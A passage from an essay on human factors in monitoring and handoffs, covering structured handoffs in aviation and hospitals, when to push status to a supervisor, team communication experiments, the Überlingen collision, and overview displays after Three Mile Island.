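The remaining risk is that the second person accepts, the first does not hear, and both act. Similar confusion arose on Air France 447 when one pilot took back control without saying so. To prevent this, American pilots learn a three-part exchange. The first pilot says "you have the flight controls", the second answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "you have the flight controls". If the first pilot does not repeat the words, the second knows to ask.

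No number of confirmations can make both people certain who has control, because the last message can always get lost. When there is doubt, the rule should be that whoever already has control keeps it. A machine can manage the handoff better than two people talking, because it can make sure that only one console works at a time. The steering system on the John S. McCain did this, but it did not require the person at either console to agree to the change. A safer design would transfer steering only when the sailor taking over pressed a button to accept it, and would then show the change prominently on both screens.

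International watchkeeping rules already apply this principle to captains. When a captain comes to the bridge, the junior officer remains responsible for navigation until the captain says specifically that he is taking over and both understand this. A captain who needs three minutes to grasp the situation can therefore take them while the junior officer continues to navigate.

The rule needs two exceptions. Someone who sees a collision coming must be able to take control without being offered it, as long as they announce that they are doing so. And a machine may be unable to keep control until somebody accepts it. If a car's cameras can no longer find the lane, it cannot wait for a driver who is asleep. The designer has to give the machine something safe to do without the driver, such as slowing down and stopping. If there is no such option, the takeover request has to come early enough for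 nearly every driver to accept in time, which brings back the problem of the slowest 2%.

Accepting a handoff settles who is responsible but, like the acknowledgements discussed earlier, does not show that the person understands the situation. The supervisor could say "I have it" and still believe that pump A has failed. The person taking over should therefore repeat the main points as part of accepting.

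### Structured handoffs in hospitals

Hospitals have tested structured handoffs on thousands of patients. I-PASS is a programme for doctors in training who hand over patients at a change of shift. Its name is an acronym for what they should cover: how ill the patient is, a patient summary, the actions still to take, situation awareness and plans for what might go wrong, and a synthesis by the receiver, who restates what they have heard. The programme also included training, a written handoff document and observation by senior staff.

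Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) measured errors in nine North American children's hospitals before and after the programme began, over 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The drop in preventable harm amounts to one case for about every 70 admissions. Handoffs took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient. Starmer and colleagues did not assign hospitals to the programme at random, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. The figure in the last row of the table barely changed, which is some evidence against this. It should also have fallen if staff had become less thorough in recording harm or if the patients had been healthier. But errors fell significantly in only six of the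 nine hospitals, and the study cannot separate the effect of the mnemonic from the effects of the training and of senior staff watching.

Researchers in anaesthesia have also studied whether handing over does harm at all. Philip Jones and colleagues (2018) examined the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. In 5,941 operations, one anaesthetist handed over completely to another. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients and operations, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

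Melanie Meersch and colleagues (2022) then ran a randomised trial in 12 German hospitals. They assigned about 1,800 seriously ill patients, with operations expected to last at least two hours, to either a complete handover or one anaesthetist throughout. A similar combined outcome of death, readmission or serious complications occurred in 30% of patients with a handover and 33% without. The result was statistically compatible with handovers being worse by about 2 percentage points, but not by 6.8.

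The trial gives stronger evidence on whether the handover itself causes harm. In ordinary practice, anaesthetists hand over more often when an operation runs long or into the evening, and an operation may run long because it is going badly. Jones and colleagues adjusted for what the records contained, but records miss much of how an operation went. Handovers in Ontario may also have been worse than those in the German hospitals, which had agreed to have theirs studied.

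Neither study compared structured handoffs with unstructured ones, so they do not contradict the I-PASS results. The two settings also differ in what the receiver can see. An anaesthetist who takes over can see the patient, heart rate and blood pressure, and so can check most of what the first anaesthetist says. A doctor starting a night shift may be responsible for dozens of children in other rooms and has to rely on what the previous doctor mentioned. If that difference matters, a structured handoff should help most where the person taking over cannot see the process, as when a supervisor takes a call about a tank in another building. Nobody has yet tested this by randomising whether handoffs are structured in both kinds of setting.

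## Sending status unasked or waiting for questions

A structured handoff helps once two people are talking, but someone has to start the conversation. When the cooling of tank 4 fails, the technician can call the supervisor or wait for her to ask. Sending information unasked is called a push, and giving it only on request is called a pull.

The argument for sending status unasked is that people cannot ask about something they do not suspect. Dave could not ask for handouts he had never heard of, and FirstEnergy's operators did not ask whether their alarms had stopped working. The argument for waiting for questions is that the person who will use the information knows best what she is trying to decide and when she has time to listen. Unrequested messages interrupt her, and a large number of them can hide the one she needs, as the alarms at Milford Haven did. A control room would do badly if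 it sent everything or nothing unasked, so people have to choose item by item.

### When an item is worth sending

Let u be the chance that the supervisor does not know an item, and a the chance that, if she does not know it, she will ask in time. Let L be the loss if she never learns it, and c the cost of interrupting her, in the same units as L. If the technician waits, the loss occurs only when she neither knows nor asks, which has probability u(1 − a). If he sends the item, he pays c for certain and avoids that loss. He should therefore send it when

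u(1 − a)L > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that u is 0.3, L is 100 and c is 5. If a, the chance that she would ask, is 0.05, its true value in the earlier example, the left side is 28.5, nearly six times c. The technician, who still puts a at 0.9, gets 3 and concludes that the call is not worth her time. With these figures, waiting is right only if she would ask at least five times in six.

The rule so far leaves out the time that questions take. If a question and its answer add a loss of k, the expected loss from waiting is u[(1 − a)L + ak]. With k at 10, that loss is 5.7 even on the technician's own estimate of a, so he should call.

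The rule also assumes that she understands the message. If she understands it only half the time, the saving falls from 28.5 to about 14, which is still well above 5. If she is unlikely to understand a message, that is a reason to check that she has, but seldom a reason not to send it.

The table applies the rule to four items, again with invented figures and with c at 5 for a separate call.

| Item | u | a | L | u(1 − a)L | Worth a separate call? |
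|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 4 has lost its cooling | 0.3 | 0.05 | 100 | 28.5 | Yes |
| The spare tank is full | 0.6 | 0.2 | 80 | 38.4 | Yes |
| How long before tank 4 is too hot | 0.9 | 0.95 | 100 | 4.5 | No |
| A valve on tank 2 is closed for repair | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.7 | No |

The supervisor is least likely to know about the valve on tank 2, but she loses almost nothing by not knowing. The only reason to leave out the third item is that she will ask for it as soon as she hears about the cooling. Adding it to the first call takes a few seconds, which might count as a loss of 0.5, so the technician should include it. A short message with the two or three facts she would ask for next is usually better than a bare alert or a full report.

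Each message also makes the others harder to notice, so c grows with the number of people sending. The technician sees the burden of his own call but not how much harder it makes a colleague's call to notice. If everyone applies the rule separately, the supervisor will receive too many messages.

The technician can judge L better than she can because he has seen the tank, but he also has to guess at her side of the rule, which depends on how busy she is. Ship captains deal with this by setting the threshold in advance. Their standing orders list when the officer on watch must call them, for example when another ship will pass closer than a stated distance. The captain has already weighed the interruption while calm, so the officer only has to check whether the condition holds.

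Orders to call the captain in certain situations work if officers follow them without reconsidering each time whether to call. On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The US Navy's investigation found that the officer in charge on the bridge had not called the captain, although the captain's orders required it.

### A report from the leader every three minutes

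An organisation can also have someone send reports at regular intervals, whether or not anything has changed. The US Navy became interested in this after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. It paid for research on how teams make decisions under stress, including a test of a training programme by Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty. *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999) reports the results.

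Entin and Serfaty theorized that good teams change how they communicate as pressure rises. In what they called explicit coordination, a request and its reply take two messages. Implicit coordination takes one, because a member correctly guesses what a colleague needs and sends it unasked. To guess well, each member needs to know roughly how the others see the situation.

*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes what appears to be the same experiment at one of its two sites, the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Thirty students there formed six teams of five. Each team played the staff of a warship's combat centre, led by a tactical action officer, and had to decide which aircraft and ships in the Arabian Gulf were threats. Teams went through two scenarios before training and two after, one easier and one more stressful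 each time.

Two teams served as controls and received no significant training. Two learned to recognise signs of stress and to help overloaded colleagues. The last two had the same training, but the experimenters also prompted each leader every three minutes to tell the team how he saw the overall situation, and taught the other members how to use what he said. Two observers rated each team on 15 teamwork items and 12 performance items, all on a scale from 1 to 7.

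Green concluded that training had significantly changed how well the teams performed, and Entin and Serfaty reported that trained teams improved and did better than controls. These results combine the effects of the training and the report. Measuring what the report added requires comparing the third group with the second, which in California meant comparing two teams with two others. Green also found no conclusive effect of stress, so the California scenarios were a poor test of whether reports help more under pressure. Green was a student at the school and took part in the experiment, which is another reason for caution.

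The report has a second use that does not depend on this result. Once the leader has said what he thinks is happening, the others need to speak only if they know something different. If a supervisor announces that all the tanks are cooling normally, a technician who knows of a problem with tank 4 learns that the supervisor is unaware of it, and he no longer has to estimate u. The announcement also makes silence from the others more informative, because anyone who disagrees now has a reason to say so. An overseer can therefore get better information by regularly telling people what she believes.

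Regular reports also save time when several people need the same facts. Suppose, with invented figures, that four people each ask the leader one question every three minutes, and each exchange takes 15 seconds. The leader then spends a third of the time answering. A 20-second report every three minutes would take 11%. But new facts would be delayed by a minute and a half on average, so urgent items still need a separate call.

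Researchers use the anticipation ratio to measure how much information a team volunteers. It is the number of messages that give information divided by the number that request it. If people only answer questions, the ratio is about 1, and it rises as they volunteer more. Butchibabu (2016) defines the numerator as all communications, which include requests, so under that definition the ratio could never fall below 1.

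Butchibabu then studied which kind of unasked message helps. Thirteen teams of four moved robots around a simulated building, fetching coloured blocks in a set order. Boards separated the players, who had to stay silent and could send only messages from a menu. Some messages reported the current situation, such as where a player was or what was in a room. Others announced what the player would do next.

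In the hardest task, which required six blocks in an irregular sequence of colours, the five best teams sent a higher proportion of messages about their next goal than the five worst (p = 0.039). An earlier study with software agents had found the same advantage for sharing intentions. At the tank, the supervisor would learn more from "I am starting the standby pump" than from "I am at pump B". But Butchibabu grouped the teams by how well they had performed, and teams that were already doing well may have had more attention to spare for announcing plans.

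### Sharing everything or a summary

A shared screen shows information continuously, without anyone deciding to send it. The simplest design seems to be showing each person everything the other can see. Bolstad and Endsley (1998), in *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*, tested this design on 16 pairs of people playing an air defence game.

One player, the air commander, watched aircraft approach a base and decided which to shoot down. The other, the intelligence officer, identified each aircraft using three sensors that sometimes disagreed, and sent the answer to the commander. The commander could request identifications in order of priority. Pairs gained points for destroying enemy aircraft and received penalties for letting them through. The players could see each other's screens for half of the session, and a barrier blocked their view for the other half.

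Players acting as intelligence officers were slower at identifying aircraft while they could see the commander's screen, and fastest after the experimenters removed it. Bolstad and Endsley suggest that the screen distracted players but taught them what their partner needed. Reading the partner's instructions also helped. Pairs who had read each other's instructions collected about 150 penalty points per ten-minute block, compared with about 218 for pairs who had not.

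Five of the six highest-scoring pairs relied mainly on push. The intelligence officer identified every aircraft as it appeared and sent the answer unasked. In pairs whose members knew each other's jobs, the commander asked only about urgent cases, such as aircraft about to collide. The screen never showed more than six aircraft at once, and Bolstad and Endsley expected the strategy to fail with more, because it already kept the intelligence officer very busy while the commander had little to do.

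In a second experiment, described in *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness*, Bolstad and Endsley (1999) compared six pairs with no shared display, six who could see the partner's whole screen, and six who had a small panel with selected facts from it. The panel gave commanders the sensor readings behind each identification. It gave intelligence officers a list of aircraft in order of distance from the base and the current reliability of each sensor. Each pair played at three task loads, with at most three, six or nine aircraft on screen.

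| | No shared display | Partner's whole screen | Summary panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward points | About the same as the summary | Lowest | About the same as no display |
| Penalty points | Slightly above the summary | Highest | Lowest |
| Speed of identifying aircraft | Fastest | Slower | Slower |

Pairs in every condition could talk to each other. With three aircraft, the displays made no significant difference to points. With six or nine, pairs with the summary had the lowest penalties. Overall, pairs did clearly better with the summary than with the full screen, but the summary's advantage over no shared display was small and could have been chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against showing everything than for the summary as an improvement on talking alone.

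The differences are also less certain than Bolstad and Endsley suggest. Eighteen pairs played nine rounds each, and the analysis treats the 162 scores as independent. But a good pair is likely to do well in all nine rounds, and each condition had only six pairs. Bolstad and Endsley also write that teams in their first experiment had performed worse with the shared display. The intelligence officers were slower with it, but the pairs who had started without it collected the most penalties.

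In the no-display group, under a fifth of the aircraft that intelligence officers identified were ones the commander had requested, compared with over half in the full-display group. This probably was not a sign of poor teamwork, although the researchers read it that way. The best pairs in the first experiment had also largely ignored requests. A low number of requests can mean that nobody is coordinating, or that people are sending what their partners need without being asked.

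Other simulations support the same conclusion but don't settle how much to show. Banks and McKeran had pairs run a simulated process plant and found that shared displays helped when teams did not need to maintain their awareness by questioning each other. In *Team Performance in a Simulated Maritime Control Room*, sharing more information between consoles reduced workload and gave faster, more accurate results, as long as the designers had chosen carefully what to share.

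Too much communication may also do less harm in some kinds of work than in others, since managers can read a message later but a commander with nine aircraft on the screen cannot. In *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance*, Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues (1998) found that how much management teams communicated predicted both how well they coordinated and how overloaded they were, but only coordination predicted success.

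### Learning by overhearing

People in a shared room often learn things that nobody sent them and they did not ask for. Mission controllers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston did this through voice loops, which Emily Patterson, Jennifer Watts-Perotti and David Woods described in 1999. Each loop is an audio channel for one group or purpose, such as talk between the controllers and the flight director or between the ground and the shuttle crew. A controller listens to several loops at once through a headset, speaks on one at a time, and turns up the volume of those that matter most.

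When one controller reports a fault to the flight director over the loops, the others hear it and can begin working out what it means for their own systems, so they may have an answer by the time the director asks. They can also hear when the director is busy and save minor matters for a pause. Without the loops, a sender applying the decision rule normally has to guess how disruptive an interruption will be.

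A newcomer would find listening to four conversations exhausting. Experienced controllers know what should happen next, so they notice a call that doesn't fit. The loops also have strict conventions about who may speak and for how long. Other workplaces can't expect the same results just by leaving every channel open.

Christian Heath and Paul Luff (1992) filmed a less formal version in a London Underground control room. The controller of the Bakerloo Line managed the trains, and an information assistant beside him made announcements to passengers. In one case, the controller radioed a driver at Charing Cross and asked him to wait a couple of minutes, because a gap had opened behind his train. The assistant overheard and, without being asked, told passengers further back about the gap.

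The controller did not have to stop work to brief the assistant, and he could hear from the announcement that the assistant had understood. Heath and Luff also noticed that controllers rewriting the timetable sometimes made their work easier to follow by talking through the changes half aloud, apparently to themselves, and colleagues took note. This takes the speaker almost no effort, and listeners can ignore it if they have something more urgent to do.

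Overhearing is an unreliable way to pass on essential information, since the speaker usually cannot tell whether the right person was listening. It also stops working when people put on separate headsets, type instead of talking or move to another building. The hall between FirstEnergy's operators also kept them from overhearing each other. The Houston and London studies observed people in detail but had no comparison group, so they show how overhearing works but not how many mistakes it prevents.

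Evidence from other teams suggests caution in applying these habits to a remote overseer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications* summarises research by Marlow and colleagues, who found that better communication went with better performance in face-to-face and familiar teams, but not in virtual or unfamiliar ones. Marlow (2018) also notes earlier findings that teams do better when members share information openly, and when they share facts that only some of them hold. Under the rule, a fact that only one person holds has a high u.

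### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 69 people on the Tupolev, most of them children, and the two Boeing pilots died. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, published its report in 2004.

A controller in Zurich, Switzerland, was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated at night. He was also dealing with a delayed Airbus about to land at Friedrichshafen. Technicians were working on his equipment, and he did not know that his screen had therefore stopped showing collision warnings. The main telephone lines were out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich but could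 not get through.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that picks up signals from nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, orders the pilots to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate these orders, which pilots call resolution advisories, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Nothing sent these orders to the controller.

| Local time | What happened | What the controller knew |
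|---|---|---|
| 23:34:42 | TCAS announces nearby traffic in both cockpits | Nothing of the announcements |
| 23:34:49 | He tells the Tupolev to descend quickly | The two aircraft are at the same height and converging |
| 23:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing descends, and so does the Tupolev | Neither order |
| 23:35:03 | He tells the Tupolev again to descend, and its crew acknowledges | He believes he has solved the problem |
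| 23:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" | He does not take it in, because the Airbus is calling him on another frequency |
| 23:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster | Nothing of this order |
| 23:35:32 | The aircraft collide | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. One pilot said that the system was telling them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down, but they never told the controller. He took their acknowledgement as evidence that they had understood him. They had, and they were doing exactly what he had asked, but the acknowledgement gave him no information about the Boeing.

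The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against a TCAS order. It also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller disagree. Eighteen months before the collision, a Japan Airlines captain had followed a controller's instruction against a TCAS order, and his airliner had narrowly missed another.

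Both crews had strong reason to tell the controller about the orders, because he almost certainly did not know about them, he had no reason to ask, and 71 lives were at stake. But a crew trying to avoid a collision has to fly the aircraft first, and has less attention to spare for a radio call then than at any other time. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report, and did so 13 seconds before the collision. A machine could have sent the same message without taking a pilot's attention.

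### Avoidance orders on the controller's screen

The BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, begin developing a way to send TCAS orders to controllers automatically. Much of the equipment already exists, because an aircraft's transponder can include the order in its reply to a modern radar. Air traffic services would have to show the order on the controller's screen.

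In the years after the accident, Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, examined the idea in a feasibility study called FARADS. Its researchers also ran simulations in which controllers saw the orders on their screens, and reported that the display improved the controllers' awareness of an encounter. Simulations probably overstate the benefit. In normal work a controller may not see an avoidance order for months, but researchers have to include several in a few hours to get useful results, and controllers who know what is being tested will be watching for them.

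One objection is delay. A long-range radar takes roughly ten seconds to turn, so the controller may have to wait for the next sweep. Suppose that at Überlingen the wait was equally likely to be any length from zero to ten seconds, and that the controller needed three seconds to see and read the order. He repeated his instruction seven seconds after the orders, so the chance that he would have known by then is about 40%. He would almost certainly have known before the Boeing's crew reported at 23:35:19, if he had been looking at that screen. But by then he had turned his attention to the Airbus, so he might not have noticed a silent symbol.

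The order also shows what TCAS told the pilots to do, which may differ from what they are doing. At Überlingen, a controller who saw "climb" beside the Tupolev might have concluded that it was climbing. The display would have to show the order alongside the aircraft's actual movement and highlight any disagreement between the two.

The most serious dispute is about responsibility. Under ICAO's rules, once a pilot reports an avoidance order, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating it from the other aircraft involved. If an order appears on the screen but no pilot has reported it, the controller may not know whether to stay silent or act. The international federation of controllers' associations accepted that the display might prevent conflicting instructions,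 but it wanted clear legal responsibilities and very few false alerts before supporting it.

These objections apply mostly to a display without a procedure. A simple rule would give an order on the screen the same effect as a pilot's report, but it would not have covered Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew was obeying the controller. If he had seen the TCAS order and stayed silent, they would probably have kept descending. He would have had to withdraw his instruction or tell them to follow TCAS.

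ICAO has addressed this gap since November 2003 with procedures that require pilots to follow an avoidance order even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Later TCAS software is also better at reversing its orders when one aircraft does not follow them. Both changes reduce L, the loss if the controller does not know about the order. The controller's knowledge still matters because a crew may follow the wrong instruction despite the rule, and because an aircraft that suddenly climbs or descends may come close to a third one.

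ICAO has not required the display, and practice differs between countries. Some air traffic services show the orders to controllers, while others rely on pilots to report them by radio. A service without the display may reasonably judge that, if pilots follow their orders, the remaining benefit does not justify another alert on the screen, even if it does not consider the display harmful.

Researchers could test this in ordinary service. Radars can record the orders whether or not a controller sees them, and air traffic services record what controllers say. Researchers could count how often controllers instruct an aircraft to change height while it has an active order, in centres with and without the display. If this happened in 5% of encounters without the display and 2.5% with it (both invented figures), the comparison would need about 900 encounters of each kind to have an 80% chance of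 detecting the difference. A single centre might take many years to collect that many, but several countries could pool their records.

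## Overview displays and what they hide

Power station operators have to work out how the whole plant is doing from hundreds of readings. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the control room had enough readings to reveal a leak, but the operators did not recognise it for more than two hours. The accident led the American regulator to require a summary display in nuclear control rooms.

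### Three Mile Island

High pressure keeps the water in this kind of reactor from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure, and a relief valve at its top opens if the pressure rises too far. This account follows the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny.

Just after 4 am, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds after the pumps stopped, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it until 6:22.

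At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed that the power used to open a valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes, because a command to close does not prove that a valve has closed. The operators could have corrected their mistake using other instruments, but they found another explanation for each reading or did not see what it meant.

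| What the operators could see | How they took it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The water level in the pressurizer was high and rising | The system had too much water | Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the pressurizer |
| The relief valve's drain pipe was far above its 200°F warning point | The pipe was still cooling after the valve had opened, and it usually ran hot anyway | Coolant was pouring through the pipe |
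| The neutron count in the core was above normal | They did not recognise its meaning | Steam had displaced water around the fuel |
| There were six feet of water in the sump of the reactor building | They did not know where it came from | It came from the open valve |
| The main coolant pumps shook violently from about 5 am | The pumps might break, so they switched them off | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

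The problem in the first row did the most harm. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100. The Commission concluded that leaving the pumps alone would have prevented the core damage, even with the valve stuck open.

The operators could have detected the steam from two gauges they did have, but only by combining them. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls, so what matters is

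margin = boiling temperature at the present pressure − actual temperature

Water boils at about 647°F at the reactor's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch, but at about 578°F at 1,300. Water at 590°F is therefore about 57 degrees below its boiling point at normal pressure and about 12 degrees above it at the lower pressure. The panel showed temperature and pressure separately, so operators had to combine the two readings to tell how close the water was to boiling. It began to boil five and a half minutes into the accident.

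Meanwhile more than 100 alarms had gone off. One operator, Craig Faust, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". A shift supervisor testified that even on ordinary days the room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Some important indicators were on the back of the panel.

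It is uncertain whose idea it was to stop the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same pipe. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that they shut it at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift, and most later accounts credit that supervisor. But Frederick also testified that the crew shut it because they could think of nothing else to do. The manufacturer's representative, Leland Rogers, remembered asking about the block valve on a conference call shortly after 6 am. The Commission did not settle the question.

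After closing the valve, the crew still misunderstood the state of the plant. They waited almost another hour before adding water at full rate, and then did so for only 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was out of the water. Engineers who examined the reactor years later found that about half of the core had melted.

The same type of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators had also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at only 9% power, and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to send clear instructions to other plants. The company still had not sent them thirteen months later, when the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island.

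### The safety parameter display

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, responded with a long list of requirements. Control rooms needed an indicator of the relief valve's actual position and a meter showing how close the coolant was to boiling. They also had to have a safety parameter display system, a screen that summarises whether the plant is safe. Guidance from the NRC (1984) says the display must be conveniently located, run continuously and cover at least five functions:

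- controlling the nuclear reaction
- cooling the core
- keeping the coolant system intact
- controlling radioactivity
- maintaining the building that contains the reactor

Overview displays can show the conditions that must hold no matter which piece of equipment has failed. An operator who knows that the reactor core is losing its cooling can start adding water before finding the leak, whereas one who starts from the equipment has to guess which of thousands of parts is broken before deciding what to do.

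*A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* describes a display meant to help operators detect trouble. The NRC did not require it to meet the strict standards for safety equipment, and plants had to train their operators to work without it.

An overview display could have helped at Three Mile Island if its core-cooling indicator had used the boiling margin, because the indicator would have left its normal range within six minutes and directed the operators' attention to the core. But its designers might have chosen the pressurizer level instead, which many engineers before the accident would have accepted as a measure of how much water the reactor held. That display would have reassured the operators just as the level gauge did.

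It is hard to tell from the plants' record since then how much the display has contributed, because the NRC changed operator training, emergency procedures and staffing at about the same time. The displays also malfunctioned, and in 1986 the NRC sent plants a notice about the malfunctions.

### Combining many readings into one

After choosing the functions, a designer has to decide how to combine the readings behind each one into a single status. Suppose the chemical site has 100 tanks, each with a temperature channel, meaning a sensor and the equipment that carries its reading. The display converts each reading to a score, which is 0 when the tank is on target and 1 at its alarm limit. A tank scores 2 if it is twice as far above its target as the alarm limit is. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of summarising the scores. Depending on the method, the display turns red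 if the average score passes 0.5, the worst score passes 1, or any counted score passes 1.

| State of the site | Average | Worst score | Number above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tanks at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 99 tanks at 0.1, tank 4 at 2 | 0.12 | **2** | **1** |
| 70 tanks at 0.1, 30 at 1.2 | 0.43 | **1.2** | **30** |
| All 100 tanks at 0.6 | **0.60** | 0.6 | 0 |

(Bold figures turn the display red.)

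With 99 of the 100 channels normal, the average barely moves. Tank 4 would have to score more than 40 before the average turned red, and its contents would have overheated long before then. The supervisor has to decide whether to empty tank 4. The temperature of a typical tank doesn't help with that decision, but the worst score shows the problem at once.

The worst score can also mislead, as in the third row, where a site with 30 tanks over the limit looks less alarming than a site with one. The count corrects this but doesn't show how badly any tank is doing. In the last row, every tank has warmed, perhaps because the shared supply of cooling water is failing, but none has reached its limit, and only the average shows the warming. Showing the worst score and the count together, with the average as a trend line, takes little space and covers all four rows.

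A worst-value display is also sensitive to noise. If each healthy channel wrongly crosses its limit at 1% of checks, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The display would be red most of the time on a healthy site, and the supervisor would soon ignore it. Limiting the site's false reds to 1% of checks would mean raising every channel's limit until its false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%. For the monitor described earlier, with a d′ of 3.7, that would cut the share of failures each channel catches from 92% to 49%.

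Putting extra sensors on each tank is a better answer. Suppose four independent sensors measure tank 4, each catching 95% of failures and giving false alarms on 1% of checks. If the channel goes red when at least two of them do, it catches 99.95% of failures and gives false alarms on only 0.06% of checks. It is reasonable to outvote a single sensor that disagrees with the other three, because all four measure the same tank and the odd one is probably broken. The same reasoning does not apply to 100 sensors on 100 different tanks, where the one that disagrees may be the only one reporting a fire.

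The status should also show how much more the controller can correct. A status based on temperature alone would have stayed green for the six hours in which the controller compensated for the failing pump. The boiling margin is a good model because it shows how close the coolant is to boiling while it is still liquid.

Finally, the supervisor needs to be able to get from the summary back to the readings, because otherwise she can only believe the summary or ignore it. If she can open the red status and see which tank caused it, how the temperature has changed over the last hour and which sensors agree, she can check the status herself. The NRC's rule requires trends on demand and an indication when limits are being approached or exceeded.

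### How nuclear operators monitor

Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, observed operators at two nuclear plants with different control-room interfaces. Equipment was always out for repair or under test, and many indications that looked abnormal had harmless explanations, so the hard part was picking out the findings that mattered and following them up. Designers often picture the operator of a normally running plant as someone watching for a faint signal on a quiet panel instead. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, describes this as the common assumption, and Bainbridge's warning about half an hour of vigilance partly rests on it.

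The operators had developed ways to make this easier, which is what Roth means by finishing the design. They changed the scale of a trend graph so a small movement would show, or temporarily reset an alarm so it would sound when a tank reached a level they cared about. Some left the door of a chart recorder open as a reminder to keep checking it, or asked a colleague to watch one gauge.

A fixed overview cannot adapt to the day's conditions, because its designers chose its contents years earlier, without knowing which pump would be under repair today. Operators should therefore be able to add temporary items to it. They also have to tell the next shift about these items, because a reset alarm misleads anyone who does not know why it was reset. Mumaw and colleagues observed skilled operators but did not compare crews who used these methods with crews who did not, so their study is better evidence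 of what monitoring demands than of which habits prevent accidents.

An operator at a computer sees one page at a time and can lose track of the rest of the plant, as if looking through a keyhole. Braseth and Fernandes (2024) describe overview displays, the large shared screens on the control-room wall, as a way to counter this by showing the state of the whole plant while each workstation shows the detail.

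The evidence that large overview displays work is thin. Fernandes and her colleagues cite *Efficacy of Group-View Displays in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Kortschot, Jamieson and Wheeler, 2018) for the conclusion that these displays may not have the expected effects on situation awareness, communication or the diagnosis of the plant's state. They also report the argument that what a display contains matters more than its size and arrangement. Jamieson also doubted that laboratory findings on automation apply to licensed operators. Here too, a plausible idea from human factors had become standard equipment before anyone had tested it much.

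A null result does not show that the displays are useless. Experienced crews already talk to each other and have the same data at their desks, so a wall display may help little with faults they have trained for and more with unfamiliar ones. Simulator studies also use few crews, so they can easily miss a real effect.

Researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology have studied overview displays in nuclear control rooms. Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald found little documentation of how the displays affect performance, so they ran two studies with different displays, reported in *Measuring nuclear control room operators’ performance in the context of overview displays*. *Overview of Displays for nuclear control rooms* draws good practices from interviews with eight crews (28 operators) who had seen one of two large displays. Fernandes, Bloch and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Usefulness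 and Usability of Overview Displays in Nuclear Control Rooms*, examined whether operators who find a display easy to use also find it useful. Interviews and ratings are easy to collect and can improve a design, but operators may like a screen that does not help them find a leak sooner. A more useful test would give crews a fault that the display does not cover, or make one of its readings wrong, and measure how long they take to notice.

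### Readings that are out of date

When data stop arriving, many displays keep showing the last value they received, so an old reading looks the same as a new one. During the Three Mile Island accident, the alarm printer's output was more than an hour old.

The remedy is to show the age of each reading and to change its appearance when it is too old to rely on. The age limit depends on the process. The tank supervisor had three minutes to spare after allowing for the time to respond and empty the tank. If the cooling failed just after a reading and the next arrived four minutes later, the status would stay green in between, and she would learn of the failure a minute too late.

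A summary should show the time of its oldest reading. Suppose a program calculates the status of 100 tanks at 14:20, using 99 readings from 14:20 and one from 13:20. If it stamps the result "14:20", the supervisor will think she has current information about every tank, including the one that stopped reporting an hour ago.

### Green with a dead sensor

If green only means that no alarm has come in, a tank with a dead sensor shows the same green as a healthy tank. The control light at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw. It indicated that a signal was absent, but the operators took it to mean that a valve was closed.

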